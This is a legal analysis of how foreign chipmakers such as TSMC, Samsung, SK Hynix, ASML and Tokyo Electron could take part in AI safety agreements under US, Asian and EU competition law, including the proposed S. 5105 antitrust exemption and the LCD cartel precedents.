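# Non-US chipmakers in AI safety agreements under several competition laws

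## The chipmakers outside the United States and the agreements they might join

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits cartels and the abuse of market power. Most large economies have such laws. They limit what rival firms may agree with each other, and they can apply even when the firms have a public purpose, such as lowering the risks of advanced AI. Several US proposals, including a bill before Congress, would let companies cooperate on AI safety without breaking antitrust law.

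Much of the hardware behind advanced AI comes from firms based outside the United States: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Fair Trade Commissions of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan enforce competition law for the Asian firms in their home jurisdictions, and the European Commission and the Dutch competition authority do so for ASML.

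### From a design to a finished AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the very large calculations that train and run AI models. The American companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design accelerators and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, to make them. In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the market research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) names all three as sources of the strong demand for the most advanced foundry capacity.

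The foundry builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes the cycle for one layer. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer and cover it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating with light. Other machines bake and develop the coating and etch away the excess material, leaving the circuit. The foundry repeats the cycle for every layer, and a wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips.

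ASML makes the lithography machines. A chip's finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Tokyo Electron makes equipment for the steps just before and after lithography: coater/developers, which apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, and etching machines.

An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron are the three major makers of HBM. The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory stacks in one unit. TSMC also does this, using a process called CoWoS, and Zeng reports that the company has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month.

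The latest market shares for foundries and memory come from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* and its tracker, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Those for Tokyo Electron come from Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Envalith wrote at Tokyo Electron's request without independently verifying the company's information.

| Firm | Home | Part in an AI chip | Latest share |
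|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Makes and packages processors | 75% of the foundry market, third quarter of 2026 |
| Samsung | South Korea | Makes HBM; also a foundry | 33% of HBM, second quarter of 2026; 6.4% of the foundry market, third quarter |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | Makes HBM | 50% of HBM, second quarter of 2026 |
| ASML | Netherlands | Makes lithography machines | Sole maker of EUV machines |
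| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Makes coating, developing and etching machines | 91% of coater/developers and 23% of dry etching machines, 2025 |

These percentages depend on how the analyst defines the market. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's second-quarter share at 73%, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a nearly identical figure from TrendForce. Zeng's 2026 forecast is lower, at 44%, probably because IDC's market also includes companies that manufacture their own designs. A competition authority would define the market for itself, and a narrow definition, such as foundry capacity advanced enough for AI processors, would probably put TSMC above 75%.

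### Which of these firms compete

Lawyers call an agreement between rivals horizontal and an agreement between a supplier and its customer vertical. Two rivals both gain if both raise their prices. A supplier usually loses when its customer raises prices, because the customer then sells less and so orders less. Authorities therefore scrutinize horizontal agreements much more closely.

Samsung is the awkward member of the group because it competes with two of the other four. It is TSMC's nearest rival as a foundry, though a distant one, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes Samsung and Intel as challengers to TSMC at 2 nanometres, the newest generation of chips. In memory, Samsung and SK Hynix are close rivals. SK Hynix's share of HBM fell from 64% to 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. A competition authority would take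 shifts of that size as a sign of real competition and would ask whether a new agreement between the two might weaken it.

Most of the other relations are between buyer and seller. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML gets half of its revenue from memory makers and half from makers of processors and other logic chips. Envalith lists Samsung and TSMC among Tokyo Electron's major customers. ASML and Tokyo Electron barely compete, because their machines handle neighbouring steps and a factory needs both. Tokyo Electron competes mainly with other equipment makers, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States. TSMC and SK Hynix are not significant rivals, because TSMC makes the processor and SK Hynix makes the memory that sits next to it.

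Competitors can form a horizontal agreement through their vertical relations with a shared supplier. Suppose ASML learned of Samsung's expansion plans from Samsung's orders and passed them on to TSMC, a competing foundry. Lawyers call this kind of indirect exchange "hub and spoke", and authorities can treat it as an agreement between the two rivals.

### Why a safety agreement might want them

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out the general case for cooperation among the laboratories that develop the most capable AI models. Each has reason to cut corners on safety if its competitors do, so all might prefer a common commitment that none would make alone. Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, reported in September that the labs now want a coordinated slowdown that they say they cannot arrange on their own. Nvidia's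 chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk also serves as a sales pitch.

Chipmakers matter to AI safety agreements because a developer can stay out of one or leave it, but cannot train a leading model without accelerators. Nearly all accelerators pass through a few factories. The firms that run those factories see the orders, can help build checks into the hardware, and can refuse to supply it.

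American firms could do part of this alone. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could put a location check into their own designs without anyone else's agreement. In chip equipment, TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, in the top five alongside ASML and Tokyo Electron. An American agreement would cover much less of manufacturing. GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry in Counterpoint Research's count, has 3% of the market. Micron has 18% of HBM, so a memory commitment that bound only American makers would leave out more than four fifths of supply.

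Intel is the most plausible American substitute for TSMC. According to TechInsights, Intel brought a 2-nanometre device to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. That device was Intel's own processor, so it is only weak evidence that Intel could take over making AI chips in large numbers for outside designers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which AI developers share safety information, had no contract chipmakers as members when Felstead wrote. Its six members were all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

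Even if the five foreign firms joined, customers could still turn to Chinese chipmakers. SMIC has 5% of the foundry market, and CXMT has 10% of the DRAM market, up from 4% a year earlier, although CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM figures. Counterpoint Research attributes part of SMIC's recent growth to orders moving over from abroad, but does not say whether any were for AI processors. The tighter an agreement's limits on supply, the more reason customers would have to try the Chinese firms.

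### The basic ideas of competition law

In competition law, an "agreement" can be an informal understanding or a decision by a trade association that its members then follow. Calling the arrangement a code of conduct or a voluntary pledge makes little difference.

Authorities and courts then sort restrictive agreements into two groups. A **restriction by object** (the EU's term) is so likely to harm competition that an authority need not prove actual harm. Standard examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. For a **restriction by effects**, the authority must show how the agreement affects the market by comparing conditions with and without it. American courts similarly distinguish conduct that is illegal "per se" from conduct that they weigh under a "rule of reason". The classification often decides the case, because market shares and the benefits of an agreement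 matter most in the analysis of effects, and a firm accused of a restriction by object starts from a much worse position, however good its motives.

**Exchanging sensitive information** can break the law even if nobody agrees on a price. Sensitive information is anything that would help a firm predict its rivals' behaviour, such as current or planned prices, volumes, capacity, costs, and terms with particular customers. The danger is greater when there are few sellers. HBM has three major sellers and a few very large buyers, led by Nvidia. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a pause in prices in 2026 and a sharp rise in 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix would each find the other's 2027 delivery plans very useful in setting prices for that year.

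Firms that want to cooperate anyway can seek two kinds of reassurance. An **exemption** is a legal rule that takes defined conduct outside competition law. It protects that conduct from action by the authority and, where the rule says so, by private claimants. **Guidance** is an authority's statement of how it reads the law or means to use its powers. It is quicker to obtain but weaker, because it generally does not bind courts and the authority can change its position. For example, Felstead reports that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, and that these stopped being their joint position in 2024. **Clearance** is the broader term for any act, by statute or by an authority, that allows a particular agreement.

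A chipmaker that acts alone avoids the rules on agreements but not the rest of competition law. If a firm with a market share like TSMC's refuses on its own to serve a customer, it may have to show that it is not abusing its market power.

### Three test agreements

The firms could cooperate lightly or deeply. Three test cases mark out the range, and each example below is invented.

Under **Agreement A, the warning exchange**, chip firms report customers they suspect of diverting chips to forbidden users or hiding large AI training projects to an independent monitor, who compares the reports and alerts the other firms. Suppose a small design company orders wafers from TSMC for what it describes as television set-top boxes, while a sister company buys HBM from SK Hynix and later from Samsung. Each order looks ordinary to the firm that receives it. Taken together, the orders are more likely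 for an undeclared accelerator, since a set-top box has no use for HBM.

The competition risk depends on what information the firms share with a warning. The system may need only the customer's name and the ground for suspicion. Sharing prices, quantities and delivery dates would tell Samsung and SK Hynix about each other's business. Each firm also has to decide separately how to respond to an alert, because agreeing to stop supplying the customer would be a joint boycott. The firms may not want to share much anyway. According to Envalith, a Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron was found guilty and fined 150 million Taiwan dollars over the unauthorised acquisition of TSMC's trade secrets, although Tokyo Electron denied involvement as an organisation. That was not a competition case, but TSMC might well hesitate to pool customer data with its suppliers.

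Under **Agreement B, the common verification standard**, chip firms adopt one technical specification for checking where advanced chips are and how they are used. In the example, TSMC and Samsung give every accelerator a unique digital identity during packaging, and the memory makers record which memory stacks went into it. Installed chips must answer coded challenges from servers at known places. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. A counter on the chip also records whether it is working in a very large cluster.

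Under Agreement B, the firms choose a product feature together, while each keeps control of its own prices, output and customers. Many industries set standards this way, and the standards often help buyers. Problems arise if the specification requires a patent that one participant holds and will not license on fair terms, if the participants write it so that Micron or a small designer cannot meet it, or if the firms promise to make no chips without the feature. With that promise, the standard would determine who may buy, and Agreement B would begin to turn into a limit on supply.

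Under **Agreement C, the joint supply limit**, chip firms would cap or withhold supply from AI developers that have not accepted safety terms. For example, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix might agree that from January 2027 no accelerator containing their products may go to a developer that refuses outside testing of its models before release. Most developers buy accelerators from designers or rent them from cloud companies, so the three firms would have to bind the designers and cloud companies too. By Counterpoint Research's figures, the agreement would cover about 81% of the foundry market and 83% of the HBM market.

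This is an agreement between competitors about whom to supply and how much, which is close to the standard examples of a restriction by object. The shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity that TechInsights reports makes it harder to defend. The three could probably sell whatever they withheld to other customers, so they would give up little by refusing, and an authority would have less reason to see the refusal as a sacrifice for safety. A cap on total output would be even harder to defend because it would push up prices that are already rising. The participants' stakes in AI developers would also raise questions. ASML, for instance, holds about 11% of the French AI developer Mistral. If ASML joined such an agreement, any developer cut off by it could point out that a part-owner of a competitor had taken part.

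The risk rises from A to C because each agreement takes away more of what the firms would otherwise decide for themselves. Agreement A, properly run, leaves every commercial decision with the individual firm. Agreement B removes one decision about the product. Agreement C removes the choice of customer and the volume of sales, which are a large part of competition. Felstead's list of ways for AI labs to cooperate similarly includes incident sharing, common standards and a pause in development. A pause differs importantly from Agreement C because labs that pause restrict their own work, while chipmakers that withhold supply restrict someone else's. The order is only a rule of thumb, since a warning exchange that circulated prices and volumes could be riskier for its members than a well-run standard.

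Even if Congress passed an antitrust exemption covering all three agreements and foreign firms, it would bind only American agencies and courts. Samsung and SK Hynix might then sign Agreement C in California without risking an American antitrust suit, but the Korea Fair Trade Commission could still open a case against both of them, and the European Commission could examine how the agreement affected AI developers in Europe. A Korean clearance would not protect Samsung in Brussels or Tokyo either. An agreement among these firms therefore has to be lawful under each competition law that applies to it.

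## What a US antitrust exemption gives a foreign firm

### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rival AI labs discuss slowing down together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed their own versions of the idea the same day, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

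Two federal agencies enforce antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and neither welcomed the request. Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking relief from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him calling the combination "moat-digging". He presumably worries that established firms would get both rules that newcomers struggle to meet and permission to coordinate with each other. Stanley Woodward, the current head of the Antitrust Division, was friendlier. He thought existing law had room for safety work and promised to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Division, argued that legitimate safety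 collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different conduct. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies reassured firms that share technical information about cyber threats. Amodei wants rivals to be able to agree on pace, which is much closer to limiting output, and according to Mondaq's analysis the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether they can. The same distinction applies to chipmakers' agreements. Agreement A, the warning exchange, resembles the conduct in the 2014 statement, while Agreement C, the joint supply limit, goes further than a joint slowdown by the labs would.

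A chipmaker could accept Woodward's invitation, but it could not rely on the answer for long, because President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Division and he may soon replace Woodward. Firms can also ask the Division for a business review, which states whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these reviews often take months, and that no statement by a federal agency protects firms from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law. The article's two authors helped the sponsors of the bill discussed below, so they have a stake in the case for legislation. They are right about private suits, though, because a private plaintiff can sue for three times its loss whatever position the agencies take.

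Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological advancement, apparently Buist v. Anthropic. A developer that lost its chips under Agreement C could probably show its loss more easily than someone complaining of generally slower progress.

### Whom the bill covers, and against which laws

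The main proposal in Congress is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914), sponsored by Senators Adam Schiff (D) and Jim Banks (R) and Representatives Bob Latta (R) and George Whitesides (D). The sponsors' main example is distillation, copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a document from Senator Schiff's office, describes how Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The sponsors were evidently thinking of AI developers, so counsel for TSMC or Samsung has to check how each clause applies to a chipmaker.

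The bill protects agreements between "non-Federal entities", a term from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (section 1501 of title 6 of the US Code). The definition covers private entities, including corporations, and sets no condition on where a corporation was formed, so on a plain reading all five foreign chipmakers qualify. Antitrust law also counts foreign corporations among the persons it can reach, and it would be odd to let a plaintiff sue Samsung but deny Samsung a defence open to Micron. The main argument against this reading is the bill's purpose. Schiff's office presents it as a response to the theft of America's most advanced models, and the Just Security article supports it as a way to help American companies work together. Judges usually start from the words of a statute, so the plain reading should prevail, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer the text to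 include the word "foreign".

The 2015 definition excludes any "foreign power", a term from US surveillance law that covers foreign governments and entities that those governments direct and control. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns part of TSMC, and South Korea's National Pension Service holds shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, but these are minority stakes, which do not by themselves amount to direction and control. If Taiwan's government instructed TSMC to join an agreement, a plaintiff would certainly argue that TSMC was a foreign power, though a single instruction would hardly be enough to make it one. The exclusion also affects the choice of monitor in Agreement A. A monitor inside a Korean or Taiwanese ministry would itself be a foreign power, so the firms' exchanges with it might lose protection.

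The 2015 Act also defines "antitrust laws" as the federal antitrust statutes, the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust laws so far as they are consistent with the federal ones. S. 5105 adds that a state law is consistent to the extent that it does not conflict. This seems meant to stop plaintiffs from keeping a state claim alive by pointing to small differences in wording, but it probably leaves room for a state law that prohibits more conduct. California has just enacted its own ban on monopolization, which takes effect next year according to Legal 500. A firm of TSMC's size would want to know how much of that ban the exemption displaces.

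The competition laws of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU do not appear in the definition at all.

### What the firms may do together

The bill has two protective clauses. The information clause allows firms to provide or exchange information or assistance relating to a covered AI security risk. The delay clause allows them to coordinate or enter into agreements to reduce such risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.

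Both clauses depend on the list of covered risks. The list includes AI that helps make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, AI that disrupts critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human oversight, AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to these harms, and AI that is vulnerable to unauthorized access. The remaining item, which is the most useful to a chipmaker, covers the theft, training or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security. It expressly includes concealed development that tries to evade detection or verification.

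"Assistance" includes hardware, software, data and personnel. TSMC could therefore lend test chips to a group working on tamper-proof location checks, and ASML could send engineers. Including hardware does not help a firm that wants to withhold it, because the information clause protects only firms that provide assistance to each other.

For Agreement C, the crucial question is whether a cap on chip supply counts as "limiting" the "development" or "training" of AI. There is a reasonable argument that it does, because a developer without accelerators cannot train a large model and the delay clause does not require the parties to limit their own AI. The definition of AI, taken from a 2018 defence act, also mentions systems developed in physical hardware.

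The narrower reading still looks stronger. The clause lists only things people do with an AI system. It omits making and selling components, although the drafters considered hardware when they defined assistance. An accelerator alone does not fit the definition of AI, since it performs no task until someone runs software on it. Courts also tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A Just Security article by people who know the drafting illustrates the clause with labs that restrict their own products, either by holding back a release so that the government can test a model or by giving early access only to trusted partners.

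The information clause does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. This bar does not apply to the delay clause, perhaps because any joint delay limits output and the bar might have cancelled the permission. Counsel for a chipmaker could argue that, by barring boycotts under the information clause but not the delay clause, Congress may have accepted that some agreements to limit AI would involve refusing to deal with someone. But the argument helps only if a supply limit falls under the delay clause.

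The bar lists prices and costs but not volumes, capacity or delivery dates, a gap that could mislead Samsung and SK Hynix. If the two firms could show a pure safety purpose, an exchange of their HBM delivery schedules might therefore qualify for protection in the United States, even though competition authorities elsewhere treat such exchanges as dangerous.

### What a firm has to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a defendant chipmaker would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Other purposes may make up only an insubstantial part of the action.

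That test is hard to meet for companies that profit from scarcity. Suppose Samsung joins Agreement C, and a plaintiff finds a message in which a sales manager welcomes the effect on HBM prices. Samsung might persuade a court that one remark does not reveal the agreement's purpose, but only after handing over its internal documents, and possibly only at trial. The exemption lowers the chance of losing a case much more than the chance of facing one. Handing over documents is also a risk in itself for a foreign firm, because a competition authority at home may later take an interest in what the firm disclosed in an American lawsuit.

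Firms that receive information or assistance must also use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. At Samsung, a small compliance team would probably receive the alerts and keep them from the staff who negotiate foundry and memory contracts. Each recipient must meet these requirements itself, so Samsung could lose its protection through poor controls even if SK Hynix's were good.

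The delay clause requires the firms to give the Assistant Attorney General for antitrust written notice before they begin, identifying the specific risk and the scope of the proposed restriction. The Antitrust Division does not have to approve the restriction, and the bill sets no waiting period, so a lack of response does not count as clearance. The bill keeps the notice from the public and lets the government use it only in injunction cases, but that rule would not stop the Korea Fair Trade Commission from asking Samsung for its copy.

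The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement if the firms cannot prove their defence. The Attorney General can also do so when the purpose is genuine, if the government shows that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered AI security risks overall. Agreement C is vulnerable on this second ground because the government could argue that developers without access to TSMC and Samsung would turn to Chinese foundries, where nobody in the agreement could see what they were building.

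### The three agreements under the bill

Agreement A fits best because its information clause was written for sharing information that may help to detect concealed AI development, such as a TSMC report that a supposed set-top box maker's orders point to an undeclared accelerator. Whether the clause applies depends on who the customer is. A Chinese military laboratory falls within the list of covered risks, but a private company in a friendly country that has not declared a large training run does not, because secrecy alone is not on the list. In that case TSMC would have to connect the project to a listed risk, such as weapons or loss of control, perhaps before a model existed. The firms could reduce the uncertainty by having the monitor record the suspected risk with each alert. Any joint decision to cut the customer off would still count as a boycott, which the information clause does not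 permit.

Agreement B is difficult to exempt because a common standard involves more than shared information. The information clause would let TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers exchange research and test equipment, but adopting one specification is an agreement about their products. The delay clause protects agreements, but only those that limit AI. A specification that merely lets chips report their location limits nothing, so it may fall outside both clauses. If the firms added a feature that stopped chips from working in very large unapproved clusters, they would have a stronger case for protection under the delay clause and would have to notify the Justice Department. However, this stricter version would be harder to defend in Europe or Asia.

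One endorsement published by Senator Banks's office (2026) welcomes the bill as a way to collaborate on standards and benchmarks, though the operative text mentions neither. Agreement B may not need the exemption, because American courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against their harms. Its members might also use an older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces damages for joint projects if the firms notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. According to Just Security, that law is a poor fit for AI labs because they cooperate too quickly and informally for formal contracts. This objection is much weaker for a chip specification, which takes a long time to write and would need a formal agreement anyway.

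Congress may settle part of Agreement B by itself. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the pending Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking mechanism in advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia has also announced that it will require some foreign cloud customers to use software that can show where its processors are. If the law required tracking, the firms would have less to agree on, but they would still have to settle how chips from different makers report their location and who checks those reports.

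Agreement C depends on the broad reading of the delay clause, and it also fits poorly with the bill's list of risks. In the previous section's example, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix refuse accelerators to any developer that rejects outside testing. The bill's oversight risk concerns AI that itself weakens someone's ability to monitor or control it, not a company's refusal of testing. The notice would have to identify the specific danger that each excluded developer's AI presented, and a general policy against uncooperative developers would probably not be specific enough.

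A narrower Agreement C, aimed only at entities that China or another listed country controls, would fit the covered risks much better. But it would add less, because export controls already restrict many of those sales, and Eastland expects Congress to tighten them. As the text stands, counsel should advise TSMC and Samsung against signing the broad version in reliance on the exemption.

### What stays outside the exemption

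The exemption would protect qualifying conduct from federal criminal and civil enforcement, private claims for triple damages, and state antitrust claims so far as the definition includes them. It would most help a foreign firm whose conduct abroad affects American commerce enough for antitrust law to apply. The bill has no expiry date. It also has no clause covering past conduct, so it would probably not help the defendants in Buist with anything they did before it became law.

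The exemption in S. 5105 would not block claims outside antitrust law. If TSMC passed a design company's order details to a monitor, the company could sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. A developer that lost a promised delivery could sue under its supply contract. The 2015 Act gives firms that share cyber threat information broader protection from liability, but S. 5105 copies only the antitrust part.

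The exemption also has no effect on foreign competition law. If Samsung used it successfully as a defence in the US, the Korea Fair Trade Commission could treat that defence as an account of what Samsung did, and then ask whether Korean law allows it. The bill does not order anyone to cooperate, so a chipmaker that relied on it could not tell a foreign authority that US law had required it to.

If the plain reading of "non-Federal entity" is right, a foreign firm does not need to sign through an American subsidiary, such as the company that runs TSMC's factories in Arizona, to qualify for the exemption. Signing through one would not extend the exemption to other countries, whose authorities look at where an agreement has effects and who is responsible for it. EU law, for example, generally treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one undertaking, so the European Commission can fine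 the parent for what the subsidiary did.

The subsidiary would also have trouble carrying out the agreement alone. A promise to limit the supply of advanced processors has little effect unless managers in Taiwan also refuse the orders, and a warning exchange needs customer records that the parent holds. Once headquarters tells those managers to refuse orders or hands over the records, it has taken part in the agreement. A US subsidiary can usefully run a programme that stays within its own factory, such as adding an identity code to chips packaged in Arizona, but those chips may still go to customers in Europe or Asia.

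### Where the bill stands

Congress has not enacted the exemption. Both versions of the bill went to the judiciary committees on 23 July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) and, for the House version, FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Neither committee appears to have voted on the bill since.

The sponsors had already tried to attach the idea to the annual defence bill. Latta drafted an amendment in June, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks filed a similar one in July, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The Senate ordered theirs to lie on the table, which leaves it available for later debate. The next day, a vote to open debate on the whole defence bill failed 50 to 46, short of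 the 60 votes needed.

A compromise could bring back older wording that would give chipmakers less protection. Both older amendments protect the exchange of information or assistance for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, while S. 5105 also protects the resulting agreement. Latta's version would have sent notices to the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and removed the immunity if either agency determined that the firms were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under S. 5105, the Attorney General has to make the case in court. A firm changing its production plans for several years would find the older immunity hard to rely on.

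Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year, but negotiators appear to have dropped it since. By early December, congressional leaders were close to releasing the final package. Eastland names three chip measures that they had agreed to include but does not mention the antitrust exemption. One of the three, the Match Act, would further restrict the tools that ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. The package could therefore impose new restrictions on foreign equipment makers without giving them antitrust protection.

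S. 5105 takes its definitions of "non-Federal entity" and "antitrust laws" from the 2015 Act, which expires on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. A court could probably still apply the definitions after a lapse, since a later statute can use an expired one's wording, but a bill that foreign firms are meant to rely on should define the terms itself.

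S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless lawmakers pass them or put the text in another bill first. If the bills lapse, the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whitesides, one of the sponsors, will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to write and advance AI bills. A new version is therefore quite possible.

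## How competition laws reach agreements made abroad

A country can apply its competition law to an agreement made abroad, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. Most large economies limit this reach with some form of effects test, which requires the foreign conduct to have a strong and foreseeable enough effect on the country's own market. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore cannot choose which competition laws apply to their agreement by choosing where to meet.

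### Listing the places that matter

To find out which laws apply to an agreement, a lawyer lists the countries where each party sells, where the customers are and where any harm would fall, and then applies each country's test.

Locating the customer takes the most care, because a single chip purchase can involve several countries. Suppose Nvidia negotiates in California to buy high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix makes in South Korea. SK Hynix delivers the memory to TSMC in Taiwan, which packages it with a processor. A cloud company then installs the finished accelerator in Ireland and rents it to a French developer. The lawyer should record who negotiated the price, who paid, where the goods went and where the end product was sold, since courts have decided cases on each of these facts.

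Where the harm occurs depends on the agreement. A joint supply limit (Agreement C) hurts the developers that lose their supply, wherever they are, and any buyer who pays more because chips are scarcer. A verification standard (Agreement B) changes the chips, so it affects every country where the firms sell them. A warning exchange (Agreement A) mainly affects the customers named in the warnings, or all memory buyers if it leaks prices or volumes.

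### The display cartel

The best example is a cartel in liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels, because courts and authorities in several countries dealt with the same conduct. Judge McKeown (2014) set out the facts for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, in *United States v. Hui Hsiung*. From October 2001 to January 2006, six Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers met in Taiwan to set target prices for panels. After each of these "Crystal Meetings" they wrote up the targets, which their sales offices used in negotiations with customers such as Dell, HP and Apple.

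The participants earned over $600 million from panels they sold directly in the United States. Far more panels arrived inside finished products. One estimate put the value of price-fixed panels in imported laptops, monitors and similar goods at $23.5 billion. Assemblers in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Japan and Mexico had installed many of these panels.

### The American test

Congress set the American test in the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (15 U.S.C. § 6a). The Act's limits do not apply to import trade, so ordinary antitrust law covers goods that a cartel member sells to buyers in the United States. For other foreign trade, antitrust law applies only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic or import trade, or on the export business of someone in the United States, and that effect gives rise to an antitrust claim.

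AU Optronics, a Taiwanese panel maker, and two of its executives argued that their conduct was too foreign for a criminal conviction. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions on two grounds. AU Optronics had sent more than a million price-fixed panels a month to the United States, which was import trade. The judges also found a direct effect from panels that entered the country inside other products. A panel made up 70–80% of the cost of a monitor and 30–40% of the cost of a notebook computer, so a higher panel price quickly raised the product's price. The participants also knew that many of the products were going to the United States.

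The defendants also argued that, because the agreement was foreign, the court should weigh the cartel's benefits against its harms. The judges refused and treated the agreement as illegal per se, like any other price-fixing between competitors. If a court classed Agreement C's joint supply limit as a plain output restriction, it would not have to treat the limit more leniently just because the parties signed in Taipei.

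American courts disagree about what counts as a "direct" effect. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires the effect to follow as an immediate consequence of the conduct, while the appeals courts in New York and Chicago accept a reasonably close causal link. The current memory lawsuit, described below, is in California, so the chipmakers in that case would benefit from the stricter definition.

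The requirement that the effect give rise to a claim mostly limits private plaintiffs. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), foreign companies sued in the United States over a worldwide vitamin cartel. CRS's *FTAIA Limits Availability of U.S. Courts to Foreign Antitrust Plaintiffs* (2005) explains that the Supreme Court did not let them bring an American claim for harm that arose independently of the harm to American trade, even if an American buyer could sue over the same cartel. McKeown notes that the Ninth Circuit, in a case about memory chips, required the American effect to be the proximate cause of the plaintiff's loss. Showing that the foreign loss would not have happened without the American effect is not enough.

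Motorola's lawsuit over the same LCD panels shows how much this can remove. The company said that it had bought over $5 billion of panels from the cartel's members. Judge Posner (2015), in *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation*, divided the purchases into three parts:

| Share of panels | Where they went | Value, if the total was $5 billion | Could Motorola claim damages under federal law? |
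|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Motorola bought them in the United States | $50 million | Yes |
| 42% | Foreign subsidiaries built them into phones that Motorola sold in the United States | $2.1 billion | No |
| 57% | Foreign subsidiaries built them into phones sold abroad | $2.85 billion | No |

Of the LCD panels at issue, 57% went into phones sold abroad and never entered American trade. Another 42% went into phones shipped to the United States, and the court assumed that the price-fixing had a direct effect on phone prices there. Motorola still lost on this part because its foreign subsidiaries had paid the inflated price, and Judge Posner held that the parent could not claim for their loss. He added that federal law generally bars damages claims by indirect purchasers, who buy from a cartel's customers rather than from the cartel. The Supreme Court declined to hear Motorola's appeal in June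 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics* (2015).

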